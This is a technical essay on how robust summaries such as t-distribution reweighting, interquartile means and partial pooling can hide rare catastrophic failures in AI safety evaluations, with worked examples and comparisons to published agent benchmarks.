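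Published tests of t regression can look more reassuring on this point than they should. Ng and colleagues placed up to 30% of their observations at extreme values, half at +5 and half at −5. They also left the intercept, which corresponds to the location, out of their measure of error. Their results show how well t regression recovers the effects of explanatory variables, but give little information about one-sided failures, which mainly affect the location.

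### A reversed ranking

Suppressing failures can reverse a comparison when one system is slightly better on ordinary runs and much worse in its failures. It would do little damage if it affected all systems alike. Suppose the scores on ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 2 for both systems below, and every failure scores 95.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score | 5.0 | 4.8 |
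| Failure rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Mean | 5.09 | 5.70 |
| t location, ν = 4 | 5.00 | 4.80 |

Lower scores are better, so ranking by the t location favors B and ranking by the mean favors A. Over a million runs, A would produce about 1,000 catastrophes and B about 10,000.

The mean and the t location disagree too consistently for chance to explain it. With 1,000 runs per system, A has the better mean about 98% of the time, and B has the better t location about 98% of the time. Both percentages rise with more runs. A careful evaluator using the t location could therefore report a statistically significant advantage for B, even though it fails ten times as often as A.

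B could also fail much more often and keep its rank, because its t location stays below 5.0 until its failure rate passes about 16%. At 16%, its t location is 4.97 and its mean is above 19.

If another safeguard catches every catastrophe before it does damage, it may be right to choose based on the 0.2 difference in typical score. For a safety decision, the t ranking is backwards, and readers couldn't tell that from the two published numbers.

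### Whether the fitted curve describes the failures

A defender of the t model can object that the location is only one part of the fit. Analysts choose the t distribution for its heavy tails, so the whole fitted curve ought to allow for extreme runs even if its centre does not. Azzalini and Genton argue for this approach in general. They recommend a family of distributions with parameters for skewness and tail weight, so that the model accommodates outliers and its parameters keep a clear meaning. They add that the family must be flexible enough to match the data.

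The worked example does not meet that condition. Five runs in 1,000 score above 50. A score of 50 is 26.6 scale units above the centre of the t fit. For ν = 4 and large t, the probability of a score more than t scale units above the centre is about 3/t⁴. Under the normal model, which has mean 5.45 and standard deviation 6.65, a score of 50 is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean.

| | Share of runs above 50 |
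|---|---|
| The actual runs | 5 in 1,000 |
| Fitted t, ν = 4 | 6 in a million |
| Fitted t, ν estimated at 3.7 | 11 in a million |
| Fitted normal | 1 in 100 billion |

The defender is right that the t model is better than the normal, by a factor of more than half a million, but it still underestimates the disaster rate by a factor of about 800. An operator who planned a million runs from the t curve would expect six disasters and get about 5,000. Estimating ν hardly reduces this error.

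Lowering ν further does make the tail heavy enough, but the curve then fits the rest of the data badly. With ν = 1, the fitted curve puts about 9 runs in 1,000 above 50, which is the right order of magnitude. It also puts about 17 between 20 and 50, where there are none, and another 9 below −40, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 0. A skewed t curve, such as the one Azzalini and Genton favour, could remove the runs below −40. But it would still have a single peak and a smoothly falling tail, so it would still put runs in the empty space between the ordinary runs and the failures.

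That empty space causes the problem. A t tail describes runs that get steadily rarer as they get worse, such as slips that are occasionally larger than usual. The five failures form a separate cluster, as one would expect if the system occasionally does something different in kind. The shape of the curve near 9 or 10 contains no information about how often that happens. The t model might do well when harm grows smoothly out of ordinary error, but an evaluator cannot assume that it grows this way before looking at the runs.

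Models of data that arrive over time face a similar problem of telling outliers from a new kind of behaviour. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that sorts a stream of observations into regimes and can add new ones. The model reduces the influence of extreme observations with a weight of the same form as the t weight, and it waits for a batch of observations before it switches regime. A larger batch gives more protection against stray readings but delays detection of a real change. Separating a new regime from noise requires some way for extreme observations to support one another, and the t fit has none. Five failures that all score 95 corroborate each other, yet each gets the same tiny weight it would get as a lone misprint. Waiting for batches would not help much in an evaluation, because failures that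 occur once in 200 runs seldom come one after another.

### Failures that the mean hides as well

The other reply to the critics is that the plain mean hides failures too, which is true when failures are very rare. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance that a set of 1,000 runs contains no failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A set with no failures looks the same as one from a perfectly safe system, so no mean, t location or other summary can show the problem, and neither can a list of every score.

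In the other 10% of cases there is usually one failure, and the mean does little better. One score of 95 among 1,000 raises the mean from about 5.00 to about 5.09. The mean of ordinary runs alone has a standard error of 0.06, so a reader would attribute the rise to chance. The t weights are much more useful here, because even a single failure stands out when someone sorts the runs by weight.

The choice between the two scores matters when the test is large enough to catch several failures. Each failure per 1,000 runs adds about 0.09 to the mean. If two versions of a system are tested with 1,000 runs each, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 0.09, so two extra failures start to be detectable and five are easy to detect. The t location would hardly change. Critics of reweighting are therefore right that the mean can reveal an increase in failures that the t location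 hides, provided that the reader has an earlier mean for comparison and the typical score has not changed.

Even then, the mean is not a dependable safety measure, because a better typical score can offset more catastrophes. If system B had a typical score of 4.0 instead of 4.8, its mean would be 4.91, and it would rank ahead of A despite failing ten times as often. On this scale, an improvement of 0.9 in every ordinary run cancels about one extra catastrophe in 100. Whoever chose 95 as the score for a catastrophe set this trade-off, perhaps unintentionally. With the t location, almost any improvement in the typical run outweighs any number of failures below the limit.

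The two scores are more informative together than either is alone. In the worked example, the mean exceeds the t location by 0.449. Dividing that by 90, the distance from the ordinary runs to the failures, gives the failure rate, 0.5%. But this calculation works only if the evaluator already knows that a separate cluster exists and where it is. The skewed distribution in Lucas's simulations has no separate cluster and the same standard deviation as the ordinary runs here, 2, yet its mean exceeds its t location by 0.506 when ν = 5. A gap of half a point could therefore mean five catastrophes in 1,000 runs or a lopsided spread of minor slips, and the evaluator has to look at the individual runs to tell which.

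## Handling pass-or-fail results and grouped scenarios

Many safety evaluations record only whether a run failed. Analysts usually code a failure as 1 and any other run as 0, so the mean score is the observed failure rate. Robust regression software accepts these scores like any others, but if failures are rare enough, the t model's estimate of the failure rate is exactly zero.

### Why the t model collapses on 0s and 1s

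Let p be the share of runs that failed, and set the location μ to 0, the score of a run that did not fail. Each 0 then has a residual of 0 and each 1 has a residual of 1, so the average log-likelihood per run is

L(σ) = constant − log σ − p × ((ν+1)/2) × log(1 + 1/(νσ²)).

When σ is small, the last logarithm is close to −2 log σ − log ν, which gives

L(σ) ≈ constant − (1 − (ν+1)p) × log σ.

As σ shrinks to zero, −log σ grows without limit, and so does L(σ) whenever p < 1/(ν+1).

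As the curve narrows, it fits the tied 0s better and better, while its heavy tails keep the penalty for missing the 1s small. With ν = 4, the "best" fit is therefore μ = 0 and σ = 0 whenever fewer than 20% of runs fail. Failures overwhelm the t location of continuous scores at the same limit. Laus and Steidl (2018), in *Multivariate Myriad Filters based on Parameter Estimation of the Student-t Distribution*, give a general condition for a best-fitting scale to exist. With one score per run, it requires that fewer than ν/(ν+1) of the runs share one value. For ν = 4 that is 80%, which matches the 20% failure limit. In IRLS, each round multiplies σ² by roughly (ν+1)p once σ is small. With five failures in 1,000 runs, that factor is 0.025, so σ gets close to 0 in only a few rounds.

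Above the limit, the fit exists but still gives the wrong failure rate. The earlier formula for tightly packed ordinary runs, with the distance to the failures set to 1, is exact here until p reaches ν/(ν+1). With ν = 4, a system that fails in 25% of its runs gets a fitted rate of 8.3%, and one that fails in more than 80% gets 100%.

Estimating ν doesn't help because, for any failure rate, a small enough ν puts the limit above it. Fernández and Steel (1997) showed in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models* that the likelihood of t regression is unbounded in general, so maximizing it is meaningless. The problem can also arise in ordinary regressions if the model fits enough observations exactly. *Distributions generated by perturbation of symmetry* (2009) gives the critical ν for a standard data set on ammonia losses at a chemical plant as 8/13, which is small enough to be harmless. Pass-or-fail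 data are far more vulnerable because nearly all the scores may be tied. With five failures in 1,000 runs, any ν below 199 causes a collapse.

Software can hide this by imposing a minimum on σ. For the same five failures and ν = 4, the fitted failure rate is 0.019% with a minimum of 0.1 and 0.0002% with a minimum of 0.01, compared with an observed rate of 0.5%. Both fitted values look like small but real failure rates, although they depend mostly on a minimum the programmer chose for numerical convenience.

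A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, which is a distribution over plausible values of σ before seeing the data. The common half-normal prior does not stop σ from collapsing to 0, because its density is positive at σ = 0 and the likelihood of these 1,000 runs grows like σ to the power −975 as σ approaches 0. The resulting posterior has an infinite total, so it is not a probability distribution, but a program may still print estimates from it. A prior that excludes very small values of σ gives a valid posterior, but the prior then largely determines the estimated failure rate.

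Fernández and Steel's remedy is to treat each recorded value as an interval, so a recorded 5 might stand for anything between 4.5 and 5.5. This suits harm scores that a grader has rounded. There is a simpler model for pass-or-fail results, which have only two categories.

### Starting from the binomial

If each of n runs fails independently with probability p, the log-likelihood of k failures is k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), plus a constant. It is highest at p = k/n. The binomial model has no scale parameter that could shrink to zero, and it gives every failure full weight, however rare failures are. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) also models pass-or-fail results directly, because normal approximations are most misleading when nearly all results are the same. Confidence bounds for small counts need separate care.

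The binomial model assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. This is seldom true, since evaluators usually write a set of scenarios and run each one several times. Suppose the 1,000 runs in the worked example consist of 20 runs of each of 50 scenarios, and all five failures came from one scenario. If failures were spread at random across the runs, the chance that all five would fall in the same scenario would be about one in ten million.

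A beta-binomial model gives each scenario its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and concentration φ. A small φ means that scenarios differ widely. The number of failures in m runs of one scenario then has variance

m p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), with ρ = 1/(φ + 1),

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The factor on the right is the excess over the binomial variance, which statisticians call overdispersion. In the example, matching the formula to the observed spread between scenarios gives ρ ≈ 0.21 and a factor of about 5. The 1,000 runs therefore say about as much about the failure rate as 200 independent runs would. The estimate is still 0.5%, but its standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.50 percentage points.

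### Excess variation in agent evaluations

Agent evaluations can be even more lopsided. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In one of its data sets, four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial model with the same explanatory variables, even though both allowed tasks to differ in difficulty. The researchers recommend the beta-binomial for agent evaluations.

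Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, reached a similar conclusion on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. Adding overdispersion hardly changed the ranking of the agents (the rankings correlated at 0.995 or higher), but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. This understatement is more serious for a safety evaluator, who may have to decide whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit, than for someone compiling a leaderboard.

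Some evaluations vary more from run to run. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten models search for 95 known software vulnerabilities in four repeated passes. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at least once, it also missed it at least once. A value of ρ from one evaluation may therefore be quite wrong for another, so evaluators need to run each scenario repeatedly to estimate ρ for their own evaluation.

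Repeated verdicts from an AI grader are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates graders' error rates from repeated judgments and checks them against human labels. The binomial interval for the rate of false acceptances missed the human-labelled value in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial interval contained it in 19 of 21 settings on the benchmark VerifyBench, but only 12 of 21 on a harder version. Ten verdicts on one transcript therefore give much less information than verdicts on ten transcripts, and the beta-binomial model only partly corrects for this.

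Scenarios can also be near-copies of each other. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped attack prompts by similarity of meaning and fitted one success rate per group. They found that standard methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. But because every prompt in a group shares one rate, their model can hide a single prompt that reliably breaks the system when the rest of its group is harmless.

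An evaluator can also account for groups without choosing a distribution by bootstrapping, or resampling the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only individual runs greatly understates uncertainty, and recommends resampling scenarios first and then runs within them. In the example, about 36% of these resamples leave out the one scenario that failed, so the interval for the failure rate extends to zero. The interval correctly shows that the estimate depends on one scenario, but zero is not a credible failure rate for a system that has failed five times. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a similar bootstrap with hierarchical Bayesian models. On an agent benchmark, the bootstrap's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort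 were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the Bayesian models' estimates.

### Partial pooling and the extreme scenario

In its simplest form, a hierarchical model treats a run's score as the overall average plus a scenario effect plus a run-level error. For pass-or-fail results, the average and the scenario effect add up to the log-odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the scenario's probability of failure, and binomial variation replaces the run-level error. The model estimates all the scenarios together and moves each one's estimate part of the way towards the average, which is called partial pooling. Partial pooling makes sense because a scenario with few runs can look extreme by chance, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

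HiBayES gives its scenario effects normal distributions, as do Hardy and colleagues. For most scenarios that works well, but it can be a poor assumption for a dangerous one. Take a scenario whose own runs put it 3 units above the average with a standard error of 0.5, and let the spread between scenarios also be 0.5. With normal effects, its most probable value is

3 × 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.5,

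so the model removes half of the difference. With t-distributed effects, ν = 4 and a scale of 0.5, the most probable value x minimizes

2(3 − x)² + 2.5 log(1 + x²).

The first term penalizes distance from the scenario's own result, and the second penalizes distance from the average. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(3 − x) = 5x/(1 + x²), so x ≈ 2.58. This t distribution has a larger standard deviation than the normal one, but giving both a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the answer only to 2.54.

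A scenario only 1 unit above the average gets an estimate of 0.5 in both models, so the t model still corrects for ordinary luck. The models differ for extreme scenarios because the pull of a t distribution weakens with distance. The same property removed the failures' influence on the t location, but here it weakens the average's pull on the scenario's estimate.

The effect reverses if the analyst moves the t distribution to the error in the scenario's result. In the table, every scale is 0.5 and every t distribution has ν = 4.

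| Scenario effects | Errors | Most probable value for the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1.50 |
| t | Normal | 2.58 |
| Normal | t | 0.42 |
| t | t | 0.38 or 2.62, equally probable |

When a result is 3 units from the average, the model attributes most of that distance to whichever part has the heavier tails. The result is therefore treated mainly as a bad measurement if the errors follow a t distribution, or as a sign of an unusual scenario if the effects do. If both have the same heavy tails, the data can't show which explanation is right, and software that reports a single most probable value may give either one.

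Choudhary, Sengupta and Cassey faced this choice in *A General Skew-t Mixed Model That Allows Different Degrees of Freedom*, with 450 caliper measurements of 25 crab claws. The claws varied roughly normally, but the measurement errors had heavy tails, so the researchers put the t distribution on the errors. An evaluator looking for dangerous scenarios may well need the opposite, with the t distribution on the scenario effects and a normal distribution on the errors. Choudhary and colleagues point out that earlier t models required the same degrees of freedom for group effects and errors. Those models gave each group one hidden precision for its effect and all its errors, so in an evaluation, one extreme run could reduce the weight of its whole scenario.

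Suppose the average scenario fails in about 1.6% of runs and one scenario fails in 5 of its 20. On the log-odds scale, that scenario is 3 units above the average, with a standard error of about 0.5. With the exact binomial likelihood and a spread of 0.5 between scenarios, its estimated failure rate is 4.4% under normal effects and 16% under t effects. Someone using these estimates to decide which scenarios to investigate could easily overlook the 4.4%. Partial pooling can therefore hide failures even when no run is downweighted.

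One drawback of the t effects is that they preserve an extreme estimate just as well when the scenario's grader is broken as when the scenario is really dangerous. They also limit how much extreme scenarios influence the overall average. In the example with a result 3 units above the average, the scenario has only about a third of the influence it would have with normal effects. An evaluator who publishes only the average would hide the dangerous scenario again, so the results also need to include the estimates for individual scenarios.

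For continuous harm scores, t-distributed run errors hide failures most when the failures are scattered. Suppose 19 of a scenario's 20 runs score about 5 and one scores 95. With t errors, the scenario's estimate stays near 5. With normal errors, the model uses the scenario's full average of 9.5, and t-distributed scenario effects can keep the estimate from moving far towards those of the other scenarios.

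### A t prior on the spread

Hardy and colleagues use the t distribution for a different purpose. They analysed 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks and put a t prior with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5, restricted to positive values, on the spread of each group of effects. The effects are still modelled as normally distributed. The prior only expresses how much the analysts expect tasks, models and other groups to differ, and it does not discount any run or scenario. A methods section that mentions "Student-t" is therefore not always describing outlier reweighting.

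The choice of prior for the spread still affects dangerous scenarios, because the spread controls how strongly the model pulls estimates toward the average. Hardy and colleagues estimated the spread between tasks within a benchmark at 2.41 units of log-odds. With a spread that large, even a model with normal effects would only pull the scenario 3 units above the average down to 2.9. Their prior gives a spread above 2.4 a probability of about 40%, while the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 that Luettgau and colleagues used for the spread between GAIA tasks gives it a probability of less than two in a million.

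With 165 tasks, the data can outweigh such a prior, but an evaluation with ten scenarios may not have enough data. The prior would then pull the estimates for the most dangerous scenarios too far towards the average. Even in a large data set, the spread between groups is uncertain when there are few groups. Hardy and colleagues had 13 scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), and their 95% interval for the spread between scaffolds ran from 0.06 to 1.74.

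## Comparing with the robust summaries evaluators already use

Student-t reweighting of safety runs appears to be rare. Three searches of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no published safety evaluation that fits a t likelihood to its runs. So few searches could have missed one, and a company may use the method without publishing it. For now, the worry is mostly about what would happen if evaluators adopted the method, so the evidence has to come from related methods.

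A mention of "Student's t" in an evaluation report may refer only to a confidence interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual interval, whose half-width is the standard error of the mean times a factor from the t distribution. For a 95% interval from ten runs, the factor is 2.26, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. This widens the interval, but every run still has equal weight in the mean.

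Safety researchers use other robust statistics. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) subtracts the median from each model's scores, divides by their interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), and then averages the two models' scores. An extreme score stays extreme after this rescaling. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which screens orders for synthetic DNA, drops the highest and lowest of five models' scores and averages the other three, so it trims graders rather than runs.

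*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) has the set-up closest to the worked example. It scores scenarios from 0 to 100 and runs each one ten times, which gives scenario scores that are stable to within about one point. But the stability test draws its subsets from the same ten runs, and at a failure rate of 0.5%, ten runs contain no failure 95% of the time. A scenario's score can therefore look very stable because none of its ten runs included the failure.

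### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for comparing algorithms that learn from reward. In that field, a run usually means training an agent from scratch and then scoring it. Five runs on each of the 50 or so Atari games in a standard benchmark take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, so most papers report only three to ten runs per task.

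With so few runs, the two usual summaries, the mean and the median, both have problems. Researchers rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50 on a single game, James Bond. Across 55 games, one such score adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on all the other games together. It has little effect on the median over games, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. The median is also imprecise, and in a case study with five algorithms, 26 games and 100 runs of each, it took roughly 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. The IQM pools the runs from all games before trimming, and its confidence intervals were much narrower.

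These are good reasons for using the IQM to rank learning algorithms, but they don't apply well to harm scores. The extreme Atari scores were very good, so trimming them stops one game from making an algorithm look better than it is, whereas trimming extreme harm scores removes the worst results and makes a system look safer than it is.

The same paper recommends two other summaries that suit safety better. A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the share of runs above it. One run in 1,000 can move any point on this curve by at most 0.001, so the profile is robust. Yet in the worked example its height at a score of 50 is 0.5%, which is the observed failure rate. (On an ordinary axis a reader could easily miss a height of 0.5%, so a logarithmic one would be better.)

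The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target score, with no credit for exceeding the target. For harm scores, the equivalent would be the average excess above a tolerable level. If that level is 20, the ordinary runs in the example contribute nothing and the five failures contribute 75 points each, for a gap of 0.375. Improvements in the ordinary runs can't offset a failure, as they can with the plain mean.

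### Agents that never learned

Patterson and colleagues object that trimming can remove what an experiment has found. They tested DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to predict the long-run reward of each action, and saw rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space and lost reward until the time limit. In Cliff World, some stayed in a corner forever, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately every time. They write that an analyst who drops these agents is "simply ignoring [the algorithm's] shortcomings".

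In a simple environment called PuddleWorld, a small set of runs can easily miss such failures. About 5% of DQN's training runs do very badly, so a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. In the researchers' example, all ten runs went well, the average was far too high, and four of the confidence intervals they tried excluded the true mean. One very cautious interval contained it, but was so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm could take 1,000 runs. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the mean well.

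Training more agents would not have fixed the IQM, because the failed 5% would still fall in the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards. Evaluators also often combine trimming with small samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) reports IQMs from three trained agents per algorithm, with 30 evaluations of each. If training failed as often as it did in PuddleWorld, a sample of three agents would contain no failures 86% of the time. The 30 evaluations cannot make up for that because they reuse the same agents.

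Patterson and colleagues think the IQM is most useful across collections of environments, where scores on nearly trivial tasks, such as Pong, and on tasks that are nearly impossible without prior knowledge, such as Montezuma's Revenge, can distort a comparison of algorithms. They also advise researchers to ask whether they want to know the IQM or chose it because it needs fewer runs. The argument about collections needs care in a safety evaluation, because anyone planning to deploy a system needs to know about a scenario on which every system fails, even though that scenario doesn't help rank the systems.

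The objection is stronger for safety runs than for the training runs that prompted it. A developer can discard a badly trained agent and deploy a better one, but can't undo the damage when a deployed agent deletes a customer's files.

The plain mean can also understate failures if the test cuts them short. In Mountain Car, an agent has to rock a car back and forth until it climbs out of a valley. Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per attempt. The shorter limits made the average look better and the results less variable, because they capped how badly a stuck agent could do. Similarly, a harm scale that ends at 100 understates any disaster that deserves a higher score.

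### A published ranking that depends on the summary

The reversed ranking of systems A and B in the worked example was hypothetical. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case, although its failures involve poor exploration rather than harm. It studies how an agent should choose places to explore when it gets no reward. The score is the share of the environment the agent has visited, averaged over training, and higher is better.

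The SUN method multiplies a measure of how new a place is by a measure of how reachable it is. A variant that adds the two measures instead explores well in most environments, but it collapses in some training runs on the two hardest mazes.

The table covers 13 environments with 20 training runs each. The IQMs are as published, and the medians and means are calculated from the published average for each environment.

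| Method | IQM | Median of environment averages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 (1st) | 0.870 (1st) | 0.802 (1st) |
| SUN, additive | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.825 (5th) | 0.766 (3rd) |
| SUN, goal reconsidered at every step | 0.835 (3rd) | 0.826 (4th) | 0.776 (2nd) |
| SUN, one goal per episode | 0.825 (4th) | 0.849 (3rd) | 0.746 (4th) |
| AdaGoal (earlier method) | 0.787 (5th) | 0.858 (2nd) | 0.714 (5th) |
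| DISCOVER (earlier method) | 0.742 (6th) | 0.784 (6th) | 0.701 (6th) |

Yang and colleagues explain that the median and the mean include the collapsed runs, while the IQM trims them. This holds for the IQM, which pools 260 runs and drops the lowest 65. Even if all 40 runs in the two mazes had collapsed, they would have been among those 65, so the depth of the collapse makes almost no difference to the IQM.

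The median responds to the collapses more by accident. It is calculated from each environment's average over 20 runs, so collapsed runs lower those averages, but only the middle one sets the median. In the maze PointMaze-H, the additive variant averages 0.774, against 0.939 for SUN. That moves the maze from the upper half of the variant's results to the lower half and lowers the median from 0.869 to 0.825. Without this drop, the variant would have come second. The variant's collapse is worse in the other maze, AntMaze-H, where it averages 0.091 against 0.323 for SUN, but this doesn't affect the median because AntMaze-H is the lowest-scoring environment for both methods.

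Only the mean reflects both collapses. If the additive variant had matched SUN on AntMaze-H and its other scores had stayed the same, its mean would have risen to 0.784, putting it in second place.

Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the IQM excludes both tails, since they want to report typical performance. That is reasonable for research on exploration. Someone with the budget to train only one agent for a hard maze would still want to know about the collapses, and could find them using the averages and standard deviations the researchers published for every environment.

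### Averages of the worst results

An evaluator can also do the opposite and average only the worst results. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 30 tasks, ten of them about safety. Their main safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that draw a harmful answer. They compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with the corresponding ordinary models.

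The reasoning models were 2.9 points worse on average across the safety tasks. The gap was 6.5 points on the worst five tasks, 8.2 on the worst three and 11.3 on the single worst. Unlike the mean, the worst-k averages therefore show that the damage is concentrated in a few kinds of request.

However, part of any worst-task figure is noise. The published rates are consistent with test sets of only 34 to 37 prompts for each of four safety tasks. If ten tasks of that size all had a true success rate of 50%, the worst observed rate would average about 63% by chance alone. Chen and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem, based on three tasks in each area that experts chose as especially risky or representative before seeing any results. On the three safety tasks, the gap was 6.1 points.

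The paper's overall conclusion, that reasoning models do worse on truthfulness, safety and efficiency, was the same under every summary. The paper does not rank individual models by their worst tasks, but it gives success rates for six reasoning models on four of the safety tasks, and ranking those six by their worst task changes their order considerably.

| Model | Mean of four tasks | Worst of four tasks |
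|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.8% | 32.4% |
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero | 71.3% | 94.3% |
| DPSK-LLaMA-70B | 71.8% | 94.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 75.8% | 97.1% |

DPSK-Qwen-14B has the second-best mean but, narrowly, the worst result on any single task. Its mean is almost the same as GLM-4-Z1-32B's, but their worst results are 24 points apart. The task with the worst result also may not be the one where failure does the most harm. DPSK-Qwen-14B did worst on copyright violations and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero on self-harm, and few people would consider those failures equally harmful.

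These averages are over tasks, and each task's rate is already an average over prompts. A failure that happens once in 200 attempts barely changes its task's rate, so it could remain hidden even in the worst task. A worst-k average over single runs does pick up such failures. The worst five runs in the worked example average 95, while the worst five of a system without failures would average about 11. But a system with 50 failures in 1,000 runs would also get 95, so a worst-five average measures how bad the failures are but not how common.

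*AdaRubric* (2026), which grades agents step by step, includes the most extreme version. It normally takes a weighted mean of the step scores but offers the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which one failed step disqualifies the whole run. If an agent scores 5 out of 5 on nine steps and 1 on the tenth, the unweighted mean is 4.6 and the minimum is 1.

### Robust estimates of the mean

The median, the trimmed mean, the IQM and the t location describe a typical run. Other robust estimators, such as Huber methods whose cutoff grows with the sample size, still estimate the mean.

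The simplest of these is the median of means. The analyst divides the n runs at random into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the k averages. The result is the ordinary mean when k = 1 and the ordinary median when k = n.

To see why this works, let the scores have standard deviation s. The average of a block of n/k runs has standard deviation s√(k/n), so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within 2s√(k/n) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the block averages can miss by more than that only if at least half of them do, which has probability at most e^(−k/8) by Hoeffding's inequality. The only assumption about the shape of the distribution is that its variance is finite. For fixed k, the error bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

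The guarantee is weak for rare failures. The bound needs 24 blocks to reach 95% confidence. With the example's 1,000 runs and standard deviation of 6.65, it then allows an error of about 2.1 points, while the failures raise the mean by only 0.45. The median of means could therefore be unaffected by all five failures and still satisfy the guarantee.

The result depends on how the runs are randomly split into blocks. With ten blocks of 100 runs, each failure raises its block's average by about 0.9. If the five failures land in five different blocks, which happens about 30% of the time, half the blocks are affected and the estimate is about 5.45. Otherwise most blocks contain no failure, and the estimate is usually between 5.1 and 5.2.

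The table compares the summaries at this failure rate and at two higher ones. Each column uses 1,000 runs. Failures score 95, and ordinary runs have a mean score of 5 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Summary | 0.5% fail | 10% fail | 25% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.45 | 14.0 | 27.5 |
| Median of means, ten blocks | 5.1 to 5.5 | about 14 | about 27.5 |
| Median | 5.01 | 5.28 | 5.86 |
| Mean without top and bottom tenths | 5.02 | 5.43 | 22.3 |
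| IQM | 5.01 | 5.31 | 6.09 |
| t location, ν = 4 | 5.00 | 5.04 | 12.7 |

At 10% failures, the t location has moved less than any other summary. The IQM rises to 5.31 because the failures take up places in the top quarter, which it discards, and push some of the worse ordinary runs into the middle half, which it averages. The t fit doesn't discard a fixed share of runs. The evidence about the IQM therefore probably understates how well t reweighting would hide failures at rates up to about 10%. At 25%, the t location has moved more than the IQM, because the t fit has already broken down and the IQM is only on the verge of breaking down.

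The median of means follows the mean once a typical block contains failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a block needs about 140 runs to have a better than even chance of containing one. With 100,000 runs in ten blocks, each block would have about 50 failures and the estimate would be very close to 5.45, while the median, the IQM and the t location would keep their first-column values.

The main advantage of the median of means is that a few wildly wrong scores cannot ruin it. An evaluator who scores runs from 0 to 100 may not need that protection, because one wrong score among 1,000 can move the plain mean by at most 0.1. The method is more useful when harm has no upper limit, as with money lost, where one misplaced decimal point could outweigh all the other runs combined. With ten blocks, it limits the effect of any four extreme scores, wherever they fall and whether they are errors or real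 catastrophes.

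## Telling a measurement error from a real failure

A misplaced decimal point and a real catastrophe can produce the same extreme score, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from any summary of the scores and has to read the runs. The best argument for robust fitting is that its weights help the evaluator choose which runs to read.

### What the weights add

A common outlier rule flags every run more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose 10% of the runs in the worked example fail instead of 0.5%, and each failure still scores 95. The mean is then 14 and the standard deviation 27. The failures lie 81 points, or 2.99 standard deviations, above the mean, so the rule flags none of them. In the t fit with ν = 4, they lie about 35 scale units from the location and have weights of about 0.004.

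The rule would miss these failures however severe they were. If a share ε of the runs fail and score D points above the rest, they raise the mean by εD, which leaves them (1 − ε)D above it. They also raise the standard deviation to at least D√(ε(1 − ε)). Their distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore at most

√((1 − ε)/ε),

whatever D is. At ε = 10% this limit is exactly 3, so a three-deviation rule can't flag identical failures once a tenth of the runs fail, even on a harm scale with no ceiling.

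The table shows how far the failures lie from the centre, measured by three methods. The last column uses the median and 1.483 times the MAD, which are also the starting values for the t fit.

| Share of runs that fail | Standard deviations from the mean | Scale units from the t location | Scaled MADs from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.5 | 53 | 45 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 45 | 42 |
| 10% | 2.99 | 35 | 39 |
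| 15% | 2.4 | 24 | 36 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 28 |

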